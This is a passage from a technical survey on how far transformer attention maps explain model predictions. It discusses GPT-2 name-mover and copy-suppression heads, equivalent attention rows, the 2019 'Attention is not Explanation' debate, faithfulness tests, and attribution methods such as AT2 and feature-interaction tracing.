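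To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the prediction with its output from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing any of three heads, which they call name movers, made the model favour "Mary" less. Replacing either of two other heads, the negative name movers, had the opposite effect, because these heads also attend to "Mary" but make it less likely.

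Wang and colleagues then simulated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, the figure was 98%, which shows that these heads write almost exactly the opposite of a copy.

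One name mover and one negative name mover are in the same layer, the eleventh of 12. They receive the same input, so depth can't explain why their effects differ. If both had the name movers' average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", comparing those weights would not distinguish the head that promotes the answer from the one that opposes it.

The negative head in the eleventh layer does the same thing on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tested it on a reproduction of GPT-2's training data in *Copy Suppression* (2023). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

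The two kinds of head also attend to "Mary" for different reasons. The name movers do so because earlier heads steer them away from "John", which has appeared twice. The negative heads do so because earlier layers have already predicted "Mary". Their maps are similar on this task because that earlier prediction is correct. If it had been "John", the negative heads would tend to attend to "John" instead.

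Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, reports that Merullo et al. found the smallest GPT-2's circuit in a larger GPT-2 as well, and that the larger model reused some of the circuit's heads to name the colour of an object.

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* that nearly all heads in the last layer of a 12-layer BERT had similar maps, with most attention on full stops and commas. They then compared each head's output vectors by taking the dot product for every pair of positions. One head produced similar vectors for repetitions of the same word anywhere in the text, while the others mostly linked words that were closer together.

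But the rows in each of these heads' maps can't all have been identical. If every token attended to the full stops in the same proportions, a head would write the same vector at every position, and all pairs would be equally similar. The differences that Halevi and colleagues found must come from the smaller weights outside the full-stop columns. Their result shows how much a small part of a map can matter, but the GPT-2 heads are stronger evidence that the same attention can have different effects.

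*HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads in the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The outputs of whole layers changed smoothly with depth, but most layers had at least one pair of heads whose outputs were almost at right angles. Combining the heads hides these differences, as it does with attention maps.

A layer with 16 heads has 120 pairs, though, so the least similar pair is weak evidence about a typical one. As with value vectors, comparing head outputs is meaningful only after the output matrix has been applied. The comparison also doesn't show whether the heads with unrelated outputs had similar maps. To find out how often similar maps produce unrelated outputs, researchers would have to select pairs of heads whose maps have a low JSD and then compare their outputs.

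### When different maps give the same output

Conversely, a head can produce the same output from very different attention rows. Brunner and colleagues proved this for long enough texts. If each value vector has *d* numbers, new weights must satisfy *d* equations to keep the output unchanged, one for each number, and one more because they must sum to 1. With more than *d* + 1 tokens, there are more weights than equations, so the weights can change in some ways without affecting the output.

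For example, let *d* be 1, and let three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2:

| Attention row | Output |
|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1 |
| (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) | 0.02 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1 |

The first row puts almost all the weight on the middle token, while the second puts almost none there. Their total variation distance is 0.96 and their JSD is 0.595, or 86% of the maximum, yet both rows pass the same output to later layers. The rows differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), which changes neither the sum of the weights nor the output. The set of all such changes is called a null space.

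BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers per head, so the argument applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. LLaMA3-8B's have 128, so on the maths problems of about 450 tokens that Mu and colleagues used, each head's last row could change in at least 321 independent directions without affecting that head's output. On their 40-token physics questions, the argument doesn't guarantee any such directions. A high JSD between two layers is harder to interpret on long texts because more of the difference might have no effect on the heads' outputs.

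Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row that has no effect, and they call what remains effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on separators, which is consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that changing this attention hardly affects the predictions. But effective attention isn't a probability distribution, and it can also be misleading. In the example, both rows become (0, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the third token the most weight even though the first row put 98% on the second.

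The proof already requires the alternative weights to be positive and sum to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the head must also be able to compute them. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so if each key has 64 numbers, the table of scores has rank at most 64, meaning that every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer rows.

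They built 1,000 alternative maps for each of a set of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, none of which the head could have computed. This doesn't show that no computable alternatives exist. A table of scores chosen at random almost never has a low rank, so random sampling would miss the alternatives even if there were many.

The three-token example shows that the extra condition doesn't always rule out alternative weights. If the keys are the single numbers 0, 1 and 0, a query of about 4.6 produces the first row and a query of about −3.2 produces the second. This works because the values are evenly spaced and the keys are symmetrical, and there is no reason to expect either to hold exactly in trained heads. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues' proof suggests, but can still have alternatives.

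Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, instead use one standard row to represent all the rows with the same output. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of a row that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. Both rows in the example become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the standard row doesn't show whether the original row focused on the middle token or avoided it. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, but with the same three values, the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Researchers therefore can't always compute JSD from efficient attention either.

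Two different rows may produce nearly the same output even when no two produce exactly the same output. *Exclusive Self Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors within a head tended to point in similar directions in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. If two value vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are about 0.45 apart, so moving 0.2 of the attention from one token to the other changes the output by about 0.09. This doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so it can happen in short texts too.

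Heads can also take over from one another. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the recovery. Because the prediction was weaker, these heads attended less to the right name and lowered its probability less.

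## Whether attention weights explain what a model does

Suppose a language model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and its developer explains the choice with an attention map in which "keys" has the highest weight. The explanation is plausible because anyone who knows the grammar would also have picked "keys". It is faithful only if it accurately describes how the model arrived at "are". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

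### What counts as a test

Human judgement can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong, because it can correctly describe how the model went wrong.

Researchers can test an explanation if it predicts the effects of a change. If an attention map ranks "keys" as the most important word, removing "keys" should change the model's prediction more than removing "to" (comprehensiveness), and keeping only the top-ranked words should leave the prediction about the same (sufficiency).

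The predicted effect of a change has to match the observed one, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also require the change to be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Otherwise, the output might change because a blank is unfamiliar input and not because the word is missing. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a token is a fair way to measure that token's effect.

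Different tests of faithfulness can give different results for the same method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is more useful to know for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough.

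### The dispute of 2019

Most models in the 2019 dispute were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector for each position. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier used the average to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive. Each text therefore had one row of attention weights, applied just before the classifier.

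Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each word, and with the effect of leaving each word out. For film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention and gradients was about 0.37, so the two measures put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For posts about baseball and hockey, it was only about 0.1.

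When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the mismatch came from the recurrent network. It mixes information between positions, so a high weight on the vector at "waste" doesn't necessarily mean that the word "waste" matters.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are an imperfect standard, but gradients and the effects of leaving words out usually agreed with each other more than either did with attention. This supports the premise that attention in recurrent models ranks the input words poorly.

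They also tested whether different weights would have changed the prediction. For each text, they searched for the row with the highest JSD from the original that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found rows with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative review, the original row put most of its weight on "waste" and the alternative put it on "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 in both cases.

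The one exception was hospital records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where changing the attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction depends on attending to them. Attention may thus explain one of a model's answers more faithfully than it explains the opposite answer.

The search supports the premise that other weights could produce the same answer, which is a weaker claim than that the model didn't use the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out in *Attention is not not Explanation* that such alternatives are unsurprising for a classifier with two classes. The average film review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weighted average to a single number. By the same count of equations as in Brunner and colleagues' proof, the weights can change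 in 177 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how attention weights affect a classifier's decisions. They set the highest weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Rescaling kept the layer's output, a weighted average of vectors, from shrinking to a size that didn't occur in training. In models that assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents.

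This doesn't mean the sentence was irrelevant, because several sentences in a document may point to the same answer. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items from the highest-ranked down until the decision changed. They compared the attention ranking with one based on gradients with respect to the attention weights. In all 16 models whose encoder mixed information between positions, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

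Their result supports the premise that a weight's size is an unreliable guide to its effect on the model's decision, even for judging only which of the attention layer's own inputs matter. The result doesn't depend on whether a different set of weights would have led to the same decision.

### Training a whole model to disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text. No trained model had produced those weights, and perhaps none would. They instead trained a complete adversarial model, with its own attention layer, to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. For each text, it minimized

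loss = TV(new prediction, original prediction) − λ · KL(new attention ‖ original attention)

A larger λ rewards a greater difference in attention. The table shows results for the four datasets used to test these models. F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1. The uniform model gave every token the same weight.

| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, uniform attention | F1, adversarial model | JSD between original and adversarial attention |
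|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| SST (sentiment of sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

A JSD of 0.405 means that, on average, at least 58% of the attention was on different tokens. So even in the stricter experiment, models with very different attention performed almost the same. But such models were harder to find than alternative weights for single texts, and the differences were less extreme.

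On two news datasets, giving every token the same attention weight lowered F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter left these datasets out of their later tests because a model that doesn't need its attention weights can't be used to test whether such weights explain what a model does.

They also trained models with λ set to 0, so training did not push their attention away from the original model's. The mean JSD between their attention and the original's was still between 0.04 and 0.10. Mu and colleagues' threshold for highly similar layers, 0.05, is therefore about as large as the difference between two models trained to make the same predictions.

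Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the adversarial weights were as informative as the originals by imposing each set on a simpler network that processed each word on its own. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. These adversarial weights came from a stronger setting than those in the table, with a JSD of 0.615 on film reviews, so the comparison may understate how informative the milder ones are.

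The result shows that ordinary training leads attention to informative words, but not that the adversarial model's weights misrepresent which positions that model uses. A recurrent network could copy the negative sentiment of "waste" into the vector at "was" and then attend to "was". Its attention would correctly identify the position the classifier read from, even though "was" would be useless to a network without access to neighbouring words.

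The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation. If an explanation must identify the only possible reason for an answer, the adversarial models show that attention does not qualify on these datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a plausible account can still be useful, but they too caution against treating attention as the one faithful explanation.

### Choosing a layer and a head

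Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of each model and noted that lower layers and multi-head self-attention might behave differently. In a deep transformer, each position has a row of attention weights in every head of every layer. LLaMA3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each position has 1,024 rows, and anyone who explains an answer with attention has to select or combine them.

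The mixing that caused problems in recurrent networks also occurs in transformers, because every layer after the first attends to vectors that earlier layers have already changed. So the 2019 result most likely to apply to transformers is that attention to a position is not necessarily attention to the word that started there. The search for alternative weights applies less directly, because changing one attention map in a deep model also changes the inputs to every later layer.

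Recent work has no standard choice of layer for attention-based explanations. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) treats the last layer's attention, the mean over layers and attention rollout as three separate methods. Its own method, which traces the answer back through the network, scored higher than all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested, at different layers, a method that uses attention to find which earlier parts of a model's written reasoning influenced later parts. Its main comparison uses the best layer, which the researchers could identify only by testing several.

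The choice of map still matters when layers have similar maps, and the similarity doesn't necessarily make the answer more trustworthy. Averaging the maps would partly cancel their errors if those errors were random and independent, but neighbouring layers receive similar inputs and often share an attention sink. If 30 layers each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token, so does their average, even if that token contributes almost nothing.

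In Abnar and Zuidema's subject-verb experiment, attention in the middle layers didn't match the effects of replacing words. Those layers' maps would have been no better as explanations if they had been identical.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares models to examine whether an open language model can help explain a closed one. The researchers gave the models yes/no questions about short passages, removed parts of the input, and measured how well the models agreed on the effects. Agreement was 0.451 when they removed whole sentences and 0.168 when they removed single words. The models' attention agreed about as much in both cases, so similar attention was a poor sign of similar effects.

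Most of the drop came from the direction of the effects. When the researchers removed sentences, the size of the change in the residual stream was largely consistent across models (r² = 0.86), but whether the removal made "yes" or "no" more likely was much less consistent (r² = 0.20). An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show the direction of an effect. The same limitation applies to attention maps from different layers of one model, as the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 illustrate.

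The direct test would measure how well each layer's attention predicts the effects of removing words, then check whether the layers with the most similar maps predict them best. None of these studies has run this test.

### Pushing attention towards function tokens

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) directly changed the attention weights of several language models to study function tokens, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation. These tokens might collect information from surrounding words and relay it to later positions. If the relay depends on how much attention they receive, increasing that attention should help a model use earlier context.

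They added a constant δ to the score of every function token before softmax, in all layers and heads. They tried values up to 2 and expected performance to decline less as the distance to the relevant context grew. The results varied by model:

| Model | Result of more attention to function tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 percentage points, in only two runs |
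| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10 to 30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Dangal and Shakya report that the intervention increased attention to function tokens by 16% to 24%. These are relative increases in the average weight on a function token five positions back, which rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Dangal and Shakya didn't check the weights at longer distances, where the lack of improvement matters most.

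The increase is small for such a strong intervention. With δ at 2, a function token's weight relative to any other token's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If function tokens already hold a share F of a head's attention, each of their weights grows by

7.4 / (1 + 6.4 F)

This is about 1.2 only if F is about 0.8. Averages over many heads are less simple, but 0.8 would be surprisingly high in models where the first token receives much of the attention, so the intervention may not have changed the weights as intended.

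Applying the same change to every head can also hide its effects on individual heads. A head that copies names would lose attention it uses to do so, while another might benefit, and the two effects could cancel out. The models were also not trained with such a constant, which could explain some of the harm. Blocking a single link, as was done in the small models trained on subject-verb agreement, is a more precise test.

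Dangal and Shakya found a clearer benefit from adding commas between content words, roughly at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, with the relevant context 80 tokens away, added commas lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model another position where it can gather context, whereas the constant only changes how much attention existing positions get. But they inserted the content words at random places, so placement may explain part of the difference.

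Dangal and Shakya also tested whether a steeper decline in attention with distance goes with worse recall. Each model had to pick the right made-up name from four, so chance accuracy was 25%. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B was right in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention falls by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in the LLaMA model, so the model with the steeper decline had worse recall, as one would expect. Dangal and Shakya, however, call this result the opposite of what the decline would predict.

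Better evidence for their view is that both models did much worse at 10 tokens, with about 36% correct, even though attention is stronger at that distance. But the facts were also closer together in those trials, which may have made them easier to confuse.

The study gives good reason not to treat average attention as a measure of how much a model uses a token. It tested only one uniform change, so it doesn't show that attention to function tokens has no effect.

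### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention across all heads gives a head that attends to the first token the same weight as one that finds the answer. Suppose one head puts 0.7 of its attention on the first token and 0.05 on "keys", while another puts 0.1 and 0.6 on them. On average, the first token gets 0.40 and "keys" gets 0.325. If only the second head's weights predict what happens when someone removes a word, an explanation should use that head and ignore the other.

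Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that learns this from experiments. It gives every head *h* in every layer *l* a coefficient θ and scores a part of the text *s* by

score(s) = Σ θ(l, h) × attention(l, h, s)

where the last term is the attention that the head pays to *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, the researchers masked a random half of the tokens, on average, and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs in all. After that, scoring a new text requires no further removals.

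They tested AT2 on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring parts of the text and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. They also removed random parts and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower that probability the most. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model based on Qwen, AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients. It did about as well as methods that test many removals for every new text.

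The difference was large for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. In one example, the model answered a question about the shortest field goal by the football player Neil Rackers. A head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the text, "27", "21" and "25", while average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

AT2 has an advantage in these tests because it learns from the same kind of text removal that the tests use. But coefficients trained on a general dataset also worked on new tasks, and coefficients trained on single tokens worked for sentences. This is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about which parts of a text matter, even in models where the average weight is misleading.

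The coefficients don't show which layer is responsible for the model's output. If two heads have the same map on every text, the score depends only on the sum of their coefficients, so 0.6 and 0 fit the data as well as 0.3 and 0.3. The more similar two layers' maps are, the less AT2 can distinguish their roles. A head could also get a high coefficient just because its attention resembles that of the head that affects the output.

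*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. It predicts the effect of blocking a region of the image from the attention of all heads, which number 1,152 in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads each. The researchers collected these features only from cases in which the model's final answer was correct, so a separate test is needed to show whether the method is equally faithful for wrong answers, which users may most want to understand.

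### Explaining the weights themselves

AT2 predicts the effect of removing a word, but it doesn't explain why a head attended to it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this by splitting attention scores into parts. They first use a separate network to express the vector at each position as a sum of features, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because a score is a product of a query and a key, it splits into one term for every pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors.

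In the toy row for "are", "keys" scored 3 and "cabinet" scored 2. A breakdown might show that the match between a verb and a noun adds 2 to both scores, while the match between a plural verb and a plural noun adds 1 only to "keys". This head would then attend to nouns, and more strongly to plural ones, which the weight of 0.61 alone doesn't show.

But the score of "keys" doesn't fully determine its weight. If "boxes", another plural noun with a score of 3, replaced "cabinet", the weight on "keys" would fall from 0.61 to 0.44 even though its score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically explain this competition between positions.

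The researchers checked several of their explanations by changing features. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude Haiku 3.5 completes it with "Sally". The breakdown suggested that some heads find the name partly through the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally". When the researchers removed this feature only from those heads' keys, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

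They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise attended to "Sally" in place of the changed ones. A test that disabled only one head could have wrongly suggested that attention to the name didn't matter.

In another case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, the first set attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no".

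The two answers differ in which heads attend to "banana". Both sets of heads link the same two words, so a map averaged over all heads might look much the same for a yellow banana and a red one.

These checks are stronger than a match between attention and human intuition, because the researchers predicted how both the attention and the answer would change. However, the checks cover only a few selected prompts, and the unexplained error terms sometimes hid part of the computation. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space of queries and keys differently, by looking for small groups of directions that people can interpret. They first tested their method in a simplified setting.

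### What a map supports on its own

An attention map shows which positions a head can read from directly and limits how much the head's output can depend on any one of them. If a token has a weight of *w*, removing it and rescaling the others changes the row by a TV distance of *w*. As with reused maps, the head's output then changes by at most *w* times the largest distance between two value vectors. A weight of nearly 0 therefore rules out a large direct contribution to that head's output, unless the value vectors are very far apart. A high weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, and no weight, high or low, measures the information that arrives through other heads or positions.

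*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the model. Suppose a decoder has processed "The keys to the cabinet", and at the position of "cabinet", one head gives "keys" an attention weight of 0.6. The table lists the evidence needed to support some claims about this head.

| Claim | Evidence |
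|---|---|
| The head can read from the position of "keys" | The map itself |
| The head finds subjects, not just plural nouns | Maps for sentences where the two differ |
| The word "keys" affects the next word by some route | Replace "keys" and measure the prediction |
| The head's direct link to "keys" affects the next word | Block that link and measure the prediction |
| The head passes on whether the subject is plural | Swap in its output from the sentence with "key" |

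Testing the last three claims requires an intervention. If blocking the link changes nothing, researchers still have to check whether another head has compensated for the loss before they conclude that the model didn't use the link.
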